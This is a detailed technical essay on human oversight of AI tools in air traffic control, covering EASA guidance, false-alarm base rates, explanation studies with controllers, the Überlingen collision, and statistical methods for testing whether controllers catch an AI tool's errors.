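Suppose a detector catches 99% of conflicts and raises a false alarm for 1% of the pairs of aircraft that are safe. (It is less accurate than the tool in the earlier worked example, and all the numbers here are invented.) The sector has two conflicts an hour, and in that hour the detector checks 2,000 pairs. It correctly flags 1.98 conflicts on average, but it also flags 1% of the 1,998 safe pairs, which is about 20. The share of alerts that are real is therefore:

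$$\frac{1.98}{1.98 + 19.98} \approx 0.09$$

Only one alert in eleven is real, and the controller gets an alert about every three minutes. Catching the last 1% of conflicts would hardly change this. Lowering the false alarm rate would help far more, because safe pairs of aircraft outnumber conflicts by almost a thousand to one. If that rate fell to 0.1%, about half of the alerts would be real.

The easiest way to reduce false alarms is to make the detector wait for stronger evidence, but it will then miss more conflicts. Suppose the stricter setting catches 95% of conflicts. Whether that makes it the worse design depends on how controllers respond to the alerts. In the table, we assume that they wrongly dismiss 10% of real alerts when most alerts are false, but only 1% when half are real.

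| Per 100 hours, with 200 conflicts | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that are real | 9% | 49% |
| Conflicts the detector misses | 2 | 10 |
| Real alerts the controller dismisses | 20 | 2 |
| Conflicts for which the alert fails | 22 | 12 |

Under these assumptions, the less sensitive detector protects better. If the dismissal rate at the sensitive setting were 2%, the result would be reversed, so a designer needs to measure how controllers respond before choosing the threshold.

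If the tool used both settings at once, with an audible alert for strong evidence and a muted colour for weak evidence, the controller would see about 18 muted markings an hour. Only one in roughly 225 of these would be a real conflict, so people would soon stop looking at them. Weak evidence is more useful where it does not distract the controller, for example as a line that appears only when the controller selects one of the aircraft.

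Some false alarms are useful, though. Two aircraft that will pass 5.5 nautical miles apart are legally separated, but many controllers would want to watch them. A test should count alerts about such pairs separately from alerts about aircraft that will pass 20 miles apart.

### Showing uncertainty

A controller who reads that the detector is "99% accurate" may well think that each alert is 99% likely to be right, when the true figure is 9%. EASA expects developers to build in an indication of confidence based on measurements or on a calculation of uncertainty, but it doesn't prescribe how to display it to the end user.

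For the conflict tool, a range of distances would be more useful than a percentage. "Closest approach 4 to 9 nautical miles" lets the controller compare the prediction with the 5-mile minimum and judge whether to act now or wait a minute for a better estimate. The range is trustworthy only inside the operational domain. If an aircraft's engine type is rare in the training records, the model might calculate a narrow range around the wrong value, so the tool should mark the aircraft as outside its domain and show no range.

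EASA also expects training and instructions to cover how the end user should respond to such a warning. Without a procedure, a controller who sees a "low confidence" label still has to solve the original problem, but with less time.

### What to explain, and when

EASA defines an explanation as relevant if the recipient can use it to judge whether a decision or action is appropriate. The explanation might include the goal, the factors the system considered, the weight it gave them, the source of the data, or a trade-off such as safety margin against fuel. Nobody could read all of that while controlling traffic, so the designer has to choose what to include.

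Suppose version 2 proposes a 15-degree right turn because it predicts that a climbing aircraft will reach another's altitude in six minutes. The first line could give the closest distance between the two aircraft, such as 8 nautical miles with the turn and 3 without it. EASA wants controllers to be able to ask for more detail, and the tool could then show the climb rate it assumed and the other solutions it rejected.

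The climb rate is the most useful of these details, because the controller can compare it with how fast the aircraft is climbing now. The two distances come from the same prediction as the turn, so if the prediction is wrong, the distances will be wrong too and will make the turn look sensible. EASA has an objective that explanations must be valid, but suggests no method for showing that they are.

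EASA advises giving information about short-term, tactical actions before the action, but it also says that real-time explanations bring no benefit in time-critical situations. A turn to avoid a conflict two minutes away is both tactical and time-critical, so both pieces of guidance apply. A designer can follow both by showing the action first and leaving the reasons for later. Before version 3 sends a turn, it shows which aircraft will turn and in which direction. The reasons remain available for when the controller has time or an instructor reviews the shift. Training can also provide some explanations in advance. A controller who has learned that the tool always gives priority to turning the aircraft behind needs no explanation when it does so.

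EASA wants the amount of detail in an explanation to depend on the task, the time available, and the person's expertise and trust in the system. It observes that someone who trusts the system may accept a shorter explanation, while someone who doesn't may ask for more. This is a plausible description of people's preferences, but it would be a risky design rule, because the people most likely to over-rely on the tool would get the least information for checking it. In a separate ethics objective, EASA asks applicants to ensure that a system bears "no risk of creating over-reliance". Research on complacency and automation bias suggests that no useful system could meet that literally. An applicant could more realistically show that a particular explanation doesn't make over-reliance worse.

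### Explanations tested on controllers

The European ARTIMATION project compared three displays for a tool that resolves conflicts. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, describe its test with 21 people, about half of them experienced controllers and half students near the end of their training. An algorithm searched through many combinations of flight paths and picked the best one. Participants saw the result in one of three forms:

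- **Black box:** the proposed paths, the instructions to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
- **Heat map:** the same solution over coloured areas that showed where each aircraft could and couldn't safely fly.
- **Storyboard:** a series of pictures of the solution over time, with an alternative and the last moment at which the controller could still act.

Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the proposal for 30 to 60 seconds, and drew the solution they would use. They then rated how well they had understood the proposal.

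Participants understood the display without an explanation significantly better than the storyboard and found it more acceptable than either alternative. For understanding how the tool had reached its solution, the experts gave it 4.0 out of 5, the heat map 3.5 and the storyboard 3.2, but these differences were not significant. All the experts said they preferred the display without an explanation, mainly because it let them decide faster. Trust didn't differ significantly between the three displays.

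The plain display had an advantage because it resembled tools the experts already used, and they had little practice with the other two. Some students liked the heat map because it let them work out their own solution. Participants also thought the richer displays would suit training or planning, where people have time to study them.

Participants feared that controllers who trusted such a tool would carry out its proposals without checking them. Students in particular said they doubted their own proposals when the tool's differed. The researchers recorded these as opinions and didn't measure either effect.

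### Advice that matches the controller's own style

Another way to make advice easier to judge is to propose what the controller would have done anyway. The MUFASA project tested this with 16 controllers by disguising recordings of their own earlier solutions as advice from a machine. The controllers accepted this advice more often, and responded faster, than when the advice differed from their own solutions, but they still sometimes rejected it. To find out why, Westin, Borst and Hilburn ran further simulations with 14 controllers, described in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. They considered whether controllers solved problems inconsistently, distrusted the source, or were affected by how the display presented the solution.

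The later MAHALO project used machine learning and also varied the explanation. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues report data from 32 controllers, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Some weeks later, they supervised an automated agent that proposed three kinds of turn: personal turns based on the controller's own earlier solutions, group turns based on everybody's, and optimised turns that ignored the controllers' habits. The display showed the turn alone, the turn with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or the turn with both the diagram and a written explanation. Every controller saw all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios.

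| Site and scenario | Advice that controllers agreed with most | Separation the optimised advice aimed for |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimised, ahead of personal and group | 6.6 nautical miles |
| Italy, B | No overall difference; ratings depended on the kind of explanation | 7.7 |
| Sweden, A | Personal and optimised, ahead of group | 10.7 |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group, ahead of optimised | 10.5 |

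The "personal" advice was not always closely tailored to the controller. The researchers had too little data to train a reliable model of each controller, so they based the advice on patterns in six attempts at the same conflict. Most controllers varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much. In Italian scenario A, with the simplest display, controllers rated the personal advice as less similar to their own solution than the optimised advice. That result is weak evidence about whether real personalisation would help.

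Westin and colleagues' results indicate that controllers respond better to advice that keeps aircraft about as far apart as they would themselves. This is narrower than the researchers' conclusion that personalisation makes an AI adviser more acceptable. Designers could let controllers choose their preferred distance above the legal minimum, which wouldn't require a model of each person. The researchers suggest exploring such a setting.

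Adding explanations had no significant overall effect on acceptance, though acceptance tended to be slightly lower with them. In Italian scenario B, agreement with the group advice rose as the display gave more explanation, but agreement with the personal and optimised advice fell. The researchers suggest that details about the planned separation made it easier for controllers to see when it differed from what they wanted. If so, the explanations served their purpose of helping people decide whether a solution suits the situation, which sometimes means rejecting it.

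An earlier paper from the project, *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, has a diagram in which the "perfect AI" does the right thing for reasons the controller understands. The diagram gives this label to advice that matches the controller's own way of working. But a controller and a tool can agree and both be wrong, particularly if the tool learned from that controller. For safety, the most useful explanation may be one that helps the controller spot a bad proposal they would otherwise have liked.

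Neither team describes giving controllers deliberately unsafe advice, so these experiments can't show whether explanations help people catch dangerous errors. Evidence from outside aviation is discouraging. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law school admission questions with an AI's help. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Controllers have more expertise than those participants but often less time, so an applicant would need to test explanations with both right and wrong advice.

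### Keeping the person's and the system's pictures together

From Level 2A upward, EASA expects the system to build its own situation representation. For version 3 of the conflict tool, this would include each aircraft's position and flight plan, the turns the tool has sent, and the instructions the controller has given.

The controller's instructions are the hardest to capture, because controllers give many of them by radio. If the tool relies on speech recognition and misses one, it will keep predicting a path that the aircraft is no longer following. The designer could have the tool compare each aircraft's movements with its predicted path and, when they differ, mark the aircraft and send it no further turns until the controller confirms what has changed.

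EASA also wants the end user to get feedback early enough to check or veto a Level 2A system's decisions. Version 3 could display each turn for 15 seconds before sending it. Two airliners flying head-on come almost 4 nautical miles closer in that time, so the tool would have to find conflicts 15 seconds earlier. The designer might shorten or drop the delay for urgent conflicts detected late, but the controller would then have less protection against mistakes when they are hardest to correct.

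Level 2B adds much more ambitious functions. The system should recognise a poor strategy, propose a better one, argue for it, and respond to the end user's objections. It should also detect poor decisions in time-critical situations and warn the user. EASA suggests that signs of stress in the user's voice might help identify hurried decisions.

The base-rate problem applies to people's errors too. Suppose 1% of urgent decisions are poor, and the system flags 90% of these but also 5% of the good ones. Only about 15% of its warnings would then be justified, and the rest would interrupt people who were making good decisions under pressure. Such warnings could still be worthwhile for a few easily identified errors, such as a clearance that would take an aircraft below the minimum safe altitude.

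### Speech and gesture

People can speak to a system without learning commands, but everyday speech leaves gaps for the listener to fill. "Right fifteen" could mean a turn of 15 degrees or a turn to a heading of 015. EASA separates misunderstanding, where part of the literal message doesn't get through, from misinterpretation, where the listener fills a gap in a way the speaker didn't intend. It expects the system to confirm what the end user wants, detect signs of either problem, and resolve it. The controller's tool could read back "turn right by 15 degrees, new heading 105" before anything goes to the aircraft.

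The alternative to natural language is procedural language, which has a small vocabulary and fixed word order, like air traffic radio. It is less ambiguous but harder to remember. EASA wants the system to switch to it when a conversation in natural language goes badly, but says elsewhere that it is no alternative when noise or stress degrades speech recognition. Both statements can be right if the system identifies why the conversation is failing. Fixed phrases help when the words were ambiguous, but in a noisy cockpit the system should switch to a screen or keyboard. EASA does not consider muting the voice enough, because the information still has to reach the person.

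The system should also take turns in conversation and stay quiet while a pilot is talking to a controller, unless it has something more urgent to report. If it accepts gestures as commands, it must ignore the movements people make while talking, and it should not require a gesture from someone whose hands are on the controls.

### Handling mistakes and handing back control

EASA expects AI to bring new versions of familiar human errors. Someone may skip a task because they believe the system is doing it, or approve the wrong item because the system asks for so many approvals. Version 3 could address the first error by keeping a mark on every aircraft that the tool is handling, and the second by grouping routine approvals and making unusual ones look different. To tolerate entry errors, the tool could check values before using them. If a controller types a turn of 150 degrees but probably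 meant 15, the tool would ask for confirmation and leave the aircraft on its present course until the controller answers.

When the system itself fails, EASA expects it to diagnose the failure, inform the end user of the effect on the results, propose a solution and help carry it out. This works well when a data link goes down, but is much less realistic when the system predicts a plausible but wrong climb rate. If an independent monitor detects such an error, the display should show only what the monitor has detected, for example that the prediction is outside the achievable range.

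Handing back control also takes time. Suppose version 3 is handling 12 aircraft when it has to stop, and the controller needs 20 seconds to take in each one. Taking over all of them would last four minutes. A message that says only "automation unavailable" would leave the controller to find the urgent cases alone. A better design would:

- warn the controller when conditions approach the edge of the operational domain, before the tool has to stop;
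- list the aircraft in order of how soon each needs an instruction;
- show the turns that the tool has already sent, including any that a pilot has not yet acknowledged;
- send nothing more to an aircraft once the controller has taken it back.

The third item matters if the model fails halfway through a solution, when one aircraft has turned and the other has not. Ordinary software that doesn't use the failed model's predictions should order the list.

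### Who has the final word

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was working at two stations while a colleague rested. Technicians were servicing the radar system, so its visual conflict warning was off, and the main telephone line was out of service. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't reach Zurich.

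The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend, 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the TCAS units on the two aircraft issued coordinated instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots obeyed TCAS. The Tupolev's pilots had already started to descend, and they followed the controller, who had no display of the TCAS instructions and repeated the order to descend. The aircraft collided while both were descending, and all 71 people on board died.

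Either instruction would probably have worked on its own. German investigators found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's operations manual, for instance, treated the controller's instructions as the most important protection against collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. The crew had well under a minute to decide for themselves whether the controller or TCAS had authority.

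The International Civil Aviation Organization then made explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. Engineers also revised TCAS, and version 7.1 is better at reversing its instructions when one aircraft doesn't comply and both keep moving in the same direction. The EU required it on existing airliners by December 2015.

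TCAS has priority over the controller because it acts only in the last seconds, the units on the two aircraft coordinate with each other, and the controller's radar picture may be several seconds old. These reasons would not justify giving a learned tool priority over a controller several minutes before a conflict. A rule that "the human decides" would also have been inadequate at Überlingen, because the controller and the pilots were all human and had different information.

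For version 3 of the conflict tool, the designer and the air traffic service provider could set this order in advance:

1. A TCAS instruction overrides everything else.
2. A controller's instruction overrides the tool.
3. The tool may instruct only the aircraft that the controller has left to it.

The order works only if the tool receives notice when an aircraft is responding to TCAS. Otherwise it could send a contrary instruction, much as the controller did in 2002. Pilots also need to know whether a message comes from the tool or the controller, since they might otherwise take the newest message as the valid one.

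### The pilots' objection to opaque systems

The European Cockpit Association, which wants humans to remain the sole decision-makers, also told Halldale that "black box" AI systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if people cannot understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. It said an AI system may reach the edge of its operational domain and stop giving answers, or invent a solution without telling the end user. It wants AI to meet the same standards as every other aircraft system.

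One reply is that pilots already trust equipment that most of them couldn't explain, such as the software in a flight control computer, because it has passed its tests, behaves predictably and warns them when it fails. On this view, measured performance and continuous monitoring can justify the same trust in a neural network. EASA accepts part of this reasoning, since it lets an output monitor and a conventional backup compensate for some gaps in explainability. EASA also told Halldale that its rule proposal requires organisations to define performance indicators, detect deviations in service and keep traceable records.

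Engineers can usually trace a flight control computer's errors to a faulty line of code or requirement, but they can log every calculation in a neural network and still not know why the result was wrong. EASA's objectives on recording would let investigators reconstruct the system's inputs and outputs. That may be enough to reproduce an error, but not always to show that a correction has removed similar ones.

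How far a model's performance can replace an understanding of it depends on how severe a failure would be. If an aid's worst error would have a minor or major effect, developers can collect enough test cases to support the required failure rate, and a monitor can catch many of the remaining errors. No practical amount of testing is enough for functions whose failure would be catastrophic, so the association's objection is strongest there. EASA's current limits on criticality already keep learned models out of those functions.

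The association's demand is also more convincing for engineers and investigators than for pilots in flight. In its September 2026 paper for the Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA says the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. A crew with a minute to act needs to know what the system is about to do, whether it is inside its operational domain and how to stop it. The crew would not have time to read an account of the network's reasoning. ARTIMATION's experts, who had up to a minute for a single conflict, preferred the display without such an account.

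## Testing whether operators can oversee the system

Controllers can miss bad turns even when a display meets every design objective, so an applicant has to decide what counts as success and then test the display with people. After research on human oversight had produced mixed results, Sterz and colleagues (2024) set out to define when it is effective in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. According to the summary in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), they concluded that the person needs the power to influence the system, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control, and the intention to oversee the system properly.

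Nobody can measure these conditions directly. For version 3 of the conflict tool, which sends turns while the controller watches, an applicant could record the following instead:

| Question | What to record |
|---|---|
| Does the controller notice bad turns? | Share of bad turns countermanded |
| Does the controller leave good turns alone? | Share of good turns countermanded |
| Is the correction fast enough? | Time from the turn appearing to the aircraft responding |
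| Does the correction work? | Smallest distance between the aircraft, and any new conflict |
| Does the controller understand the traffic? | Answers to questions about it |
| Does the controller have capacity to spare? | Workload ratings, and tasks left undone |

The first four rows measure oversight itself, and the last two help explain it. Average response times can mislead because they leave out people who never respond. If 54 of 60 controllers respond in an average of 35 seconds, that average excludes the six who never respond, or one in ten. The share who finish responding within the available time is a better measure.

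### Telling good turns from bad ones

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. Signal detection theory separates two reasons why one person catches more errors than another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which applies the theory to language models that check other models' work, calls them sensitivity and the criterion. Sensitivity, written $d'$, is how well the overseer distinguishes flawed proposals from sound ones. The criterion, $c$, is how much evidence of a problem the overseer requires before rejecting one. The usual formulas are:

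$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

$H$ is the share of bad proposals that the person rejects, $F$ is the share of good ones that they reject, and $z$ converts each share into a position on a bell curve. Suppose two controllers work with version 2 of the tool, which proposes turns:

| | Rejects bad turns | Rejects good turns | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First controller | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 0 |
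| Second controller | 98% | 30% | 2.6 | −0.8 |

The second controller catches more bad turns because they are more suspicious, not because they are better at recognising them. If one turn in ten is bad, the first controller makes the right choice 90% of the time and the second 73%, so a single accuracy score would wrongly suggest that the first is more skilled. Low sensitivity calls for better information on the display, while a controller who accepts too readily may need different instructions or fewer other tasks.

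These scores require many bad turns, because two or three are too few to estimate a hit rate. But so many bad turns will make people more suspicious than they are in real work, so the measured criterion may not apply there.

### Calculating overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means accepting wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. Suppose a controller reviews 200 proposed turns, of which 40 would bring two aircraft closer than 5 nautical miles:

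| | Controller accepts | Controller rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Tool is right (160) | 144: correct reliance | 16: underreliance |
| Tool is wrong (40) | 10: overreliance | 30: correct rejection |

The overreliance rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%, and the underreliance rate is 16 out of 160, or 10%. The two rates have different denominators, so an applicant has to report both. Overall accuracy is 87%, compared with 80% for somebody who accepts everything. If only 2% of the turns were wrong, the person who accepts everything would score 98% and this controller about 90%, even though only the controller rejects any of the wrong turns.

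The table doesn't show whether the advice changed the controller's mind. *Explain To Decide* (2023) points out that a person who follows correct advice may simply have reached the same answer already. Researchers therefore often ask for an answer before they show the advice, and then use two further scores, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was first wrong and the advice was right, the share in which they switched to the advice.
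- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was first right and the advice was wrong, the share in which they kept their own answer.

Suppose the controller's first answer was wrong for 20 of the 160 turns that the tool got right, and the controller switched to the tool's answer in 15 of those 20 cases. Relative AI reliance is then 75%. In the other 129 cases where the controller accepted a correct answer from the tool, the controller had already chosen that answer. For the 40 turns that the tool got wrong, suppose the controller's first answer was right in 32 cases and the controller kept it in 28 of them. Relative self-reliance is then 88%.

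Asking for a first answer also changes the task, because a busy controller would not normally solve each conflict before looking at the tool's solution. The method therefore measures how well people judge advice when they have to think first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance objectively. Twenty used this kind of sequential procedure, and 20 used novices. The scores are useful for an aviation trial, but we can infer little about licensed controllers from the typical values in that literature.

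### Questions, ratings and eye movements

Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) is the best-known test of situation awareness. The experimenter freezes the simulation at an unexpected moment, blanks the screens and asks the operator questions, then compares the answers with the simulator's record. For version 3, the experimenter could ask controllers what is happening (which aircraft has the tool turned?), what it means (which of them are now converging?) and what will happen next (which pair will be closest in three minutes?). Comparing controllers' answers about aircraft the tool is handling with their answers about the rest would show whether they lose track of traffic they have delegated.

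SAGAT relies on memory, so it can underrate a controller who doesn't remember an altitude but knows where to find it. Participants also learn from the questions what the experimenter considers important, and a freeze just before a planted failure could alert them to it. Experimenters can instead leave the screens on and time the answers, but this adds work at busy moments.

In NASA-TLX, the most common workload questionnaire, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. The ratings combine into a score from 0 to 100. People usually fill it in after a session, so the score may not reflect a minute of overload in an otherwise quiet half-hour. A low score is also ambiguous, because the tool may be helping or the controller may have stopped checking.

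Eye tracking records where a person looks and for how long. It is most informative when it shows that someone did not look at something. For example, a controller who approved a turn without looking at the second aircraft cannot have checked the separation on the display. If they did look, they may still not have taken in what they saw, which Kirwan (2025) calls "looking but not seeing" in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*.

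In trust questionnaires, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "the system is reliable". Raees and Papangelis distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A person may distrust a system and still have to use it, or trust it because its output usually matches their own judgement. Trust ratings can help explain why people ignore a tool, but an applicant cannot use the ratings as evidence that people catch the tool's errors.

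People's confidence in their own checking is unreliable as well. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) recorded the gaze, physiological signals and actions of 36 people as they completed programming tasks with an AI agent. Some of the agent's code had defects that the available checks did not reveal. Participants often missed these defects but felt highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and some saw evidence of the defect but misread it. The study tested programmers rather than controllers, but the result is a good reason to score what people catch rather than how carefully they seem to work.

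### A simulator trial from start to finish

Suppose an air traffic service provider wants to show that controllers miss no more than 5% of the dangerous turns that version 3 sends.

The provider first writes down what would count as a pass and agrees this with the authority. A miss might be any dangerous turn after which the aircraft come within 5 nautical miles of each other, even if the controller noticed it. The provider also fixes the number of participants in advance, because someone who keeps adding runs until the result looks good will eventually pass a poor system.

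The participants should be licensed controllers with a normal range of experience. Volunteers who like new technology, or who helped design the tool, would not be representative. Participants should receive the same training that the provider plans for everyone.

Operators then need time to get used to a tool that works. A controller who first meets it on the morning of the test will watch it far more closely than one who has used it for a year. Kirwan suggests simulations that last months. These would be expensive, and several ordinary shifts without a failure would still be better than a half-hour demonstration.

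The traffic must be realistic too. In a study for future military helicopters, the U.S. Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory (2022) recommended scenario-based tests of technology that affects pilots' decisions and situation awareness. For controllers, a scenario might combine recorded traffic with phone calls, pilots' requests and a storm that closes part of the sector.

Suitable facilities already exist. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) use a simulator course that a regulator has certified for training and testing new controllers, with expert instructors as assessors. Several of the researchers work for NATS, the UK's main air traffic service provider. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) presents a simulator in which qualified controllers can question an AI agent's plans, take over individual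 aircraft and replay the session. Both projects assess the agent, but a provider could use much the same set-up to assess the controller overseeing it.

The planted failure should come from the provider's own safety assessment. In this case, the tool underestimates the climb of an aircraft with the new engine type and turns another aircraft into its path. The failure happens once, perhaps ninety minutes into a busy session. Participants have agreed to a study with unannounced events, but they do not know that the tool will make a mistake. The simulator also has to reproduce any other effects of the same cause, which Boeing's tests of MCAS did not do.

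Other controllers, chosen at random, handle the same traffic under different conditions. One group works without the tool, and comparing its results with those of controllers who use the tool shows whether the tool makes the sector safer overall. Another group works in a degraded mode, such as when a data link fails halfway through a solution or the tool stops and hands twelve aircraft back to the controller.

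A baseline is useful only if the analysis separates the cases where the AI was right from those where it was wrong, because an average over all cases can hide a difference between them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) separated them for 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's two best answers made people much more accurate on the 46 questions the model got right, but did not meaningfully help on the 76 it got wrong.

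Afterwards, assessors watch a replay and judge the recovery without knowing which group the controller was in. Participants also complete questionnaires and interviews only at the end, because asking about trust mid-session could make them more wary. Every run counts unless it meets an exclusion rule the provider wrote in advance.

### What such a trial can prove

If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

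$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Sixty controllers who each face one surprise and all correct it in time therefore show only that the miss rate is below about 5%. The earlier cockpit example allowed a miss rate of one in ten for major effects, which takes 29 surprises without a miss to support, and one in 1,000 for hazardous effects, which takes about 3,000. A simulator trial of ordinary size could support only the rate for major effects.

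Any misses make the result much weaker:

| Misses among 60 controllers | Observed miss rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.9% |
| 1 | 1.7% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 3.3% | 10.1% |

A system that meets the 5% limit can easily fail such a trial. If its true miss rate is 2%, a trial with 60 controllers has only a 30% chance of producing no misses. The provider could instead plan for 124 controllers and allow up to two misses, which supports the same limit. The same system would then pass about 55% of the time.

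Trials are better at disproving an optimistic claim than at confirming one. Suppose a safety case assumes a miss rate of one in 1,000. If that rate were correct, a trial of 60 crews would produce two or more misses only about once in 600 trials. An authority that saw such a result could reject the assumption without knowing the true rate.

Giving 60 crews 50 failures each does not produce 3,000 independent trials, because a crew that misses one error is more likely to miss others. Suppose 2% of crews never check the tool and miss every error, while the rest catch every error. There is a 30% chance that a sample of 60 includes no crew that never checks. The study would then record 3,000 successes, although the true miss rate was 2%, twenty times the claimed one in 1,000.

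Repeating the failure also removes the surprise, because after the first one participants know that the tool can be wrong and that the experimenters are testing for it. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues that finding an invented citation "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to check things. Only the first failure therefore tests ordinary vigilance. Later failures measure how well people monitor when they are already alert, but they are still useful for comparing two displays or measuring recovery time. A provider can run these repeated trials with the same participants after the surprise failure and report the results separately.

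EASA notes that the guidance for CS 25.1302, the rule on cockpit design, treats the probabilities of flight crew errors as impossible to predict. It requires designs that reduce errors and help crews manage the rest, but it does not require a numerical error probability. An applicant whose safety assessment relies on a very low miss rate is therefore claiming to know a probability that EASA's own guidance treats as unpredictable.

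### Structured questionnaires for human-AI teams

Structured assessments can find problems before trials, which come late, when changing a design is expensive. SESAR's Human Performance Assessment Process is based on arguments in four areas: roles and responsibilities, the human-machine interface, teams and communication, and the transition to operation. HAIKU, an EU research project, extended this approach to AI that works with pilots and controllers. Kirwan describes the resulting 165 questions, which cover eight areas and include 51 shared with EASA's guidance.

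The questions run from the first design concept to the airline's or provider's readiness to use the system. Examples are whether the human can reject a task the AI assigns, whether enough displays show critical information that the AI has not filtered, and whether users have seen examples of wrong AI advice in training. The design team answers yes, no, not applicable or to be decided, and justifies each answer.

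HAIKU applied the set to three prototypes, usually in a full day with each team:

- a cockpit assistant that directs a lone pilot's attention after a sudden event;
- an assistant that proposes alternative airports;
- a control tower assistant that changes the order of landings and take-offs unless the controller objects.

The review of the first system produced 27 issues for the designers to consider, including whether the assistant might interfere with other alerts and how to show whether it was on. The teams found the process useful and straightforward.

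That is evidence that the questions improve designs, in the judgement of the people who made them, but it does not show that a system with good answers will have a low miss rate. Researchers could test this by scoring several prototypes with the questionnaire, planting the same kinds of failure in each, and checking whether operators missed fewer failures with the better-scoring ones.

Some of HAIKU's own "yes" answers fall well short of measured results. The teams answered yes when asked whether people could detect the AI's errors, because pilots noticed incorrect information in the simulations. Most of those errors came from mistakes in a database, which may be easier to spot than a plausible wrong prediction. The simulations of the first assistant used five pilots and then twelve. Even if each of the twelve had faced one surprise error and caught it, the upper bound on the miss rate would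 have been 22%.

The teams also reported that pilots and controllers did not over-trust the assistants. But the users knew the assistants were prototypes, and nobody had taught them to recognise faulty AI behaviour. Their caution may not last once the product is officially approved and has worked well for a year.

### Training and licensing

A trial's result holds only if later users get the same training as the participants. If the participants practised spotting wrong climb rates for two days and the provider then gives later users only an hour of slides, the measured miss rate no longer applies. The provider should therefore change the training as carefully as it changes the software.

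Many of HAIKU's users said they would want specialised training before using such tools. Eighteen of the project's questions concern new skills and training, though the teams could not answer many of them so early. For the conflict tool, a course could include several realistic but incorrect turns proposed by the tool, and practice in checking the climb rate on which a proposal is based. Judging by Skitka's students, such training may help people reject bad instructions without helping them notice what the aid leaves out.

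Licensing gives authorities regular opportunities to check whether operators can oversee the system. Airline pilots in Europe normally return to the simulator about every six months, and the endorsement that allows a controller to work particular sectors lasts at most three years. A check could include one session with a faulty tool and one without the tool, to test whether the controller can still do the work by hand.

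*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes exercises that test whether people recognise mistakes in AI advice. A provider would have to hold these drills in a simulator, because sending deliberately bad turn instructions to real aircraft would be unsafe. It should choose cases where the advice is clearly worse than what a controller would do alone, because following advice that is about as good as the controller's own judgement does no harm.

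Such drills could eventually supply the large sample that a single trial cannot. An airline with 1,500 two-pilot crews could plant one AI error in each six-monthly session and collect 3,000 results in a year. But pilots expect failures in a simulator and tell colleagues about them, and pilots whose licences are at stake will pay more attention than usual. The airline would have to vary the errors and keep the drills separate from the licence check, and even then the measured miss rate would probably be lower than in normal flying.

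### Monitoring the human role in service

EASA wants the developer to provide a way to record operational data. The airline or air traffic service provider uses the data to monitor safety in its own operation. The developer uses the data to check whether the system still behaves as expected, including when it interacts with people. Accident investigators use the data to reconstruct events.

| Purpose | What the recording must allow |
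|---|---|
| Monitoring by the user's organisation and the developer | Finding each deviation from expected behaviour, with its time and severity; reconstructing the inputs and outputs around it; following trends |
| Accident investigation | Reconstructing all inputs and outputs in order; identifying when communication or teamwork with the end user broke down; finding unexpected behaviour |

Recording should start automatically, no later than the system itself, and continue for as long as the system operates. The data must include the results of the system's own checks on whether its inputs are inside the operational domain, its outputs are within the expected performance and its confidence is high enough. Investigators may also need voice recordings or images of the end user's workstation. An airborne system must store the data for investigators in crash-resistant memory that retains them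 for a long time without power. Routine monitoring does not need such a recorder, and a separate device can store the data for all three purposes.

To learn about oversight, the provider has to record what the controller saw and did as well as what the tool sent. For version 2, this would include when each proposal appeared, when the controller opened the explanation, and when they accepted or rejected the turn. If the typical time to accept falls from twelve seconds to two within six months, controllers may have become more skilled or may have stopped checking, and a drill can help show which.

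The provider can also check the tool's predictions afterwards against the radar record, which shows how fast each aircraft really climbed. In the earlier worked example, version 1 failed to highlight one conflict in about 4,200 hours. A provider with 50 such sectors, each open for 5,000 hours a year, would have about 60 such cases annually. It could check whether the controller found each conflict and how much time was left. These errors are real and unexpected, so they are better evidence than staged ones. But they occur only after the tool has entered service, so the provider still needs a trial first.

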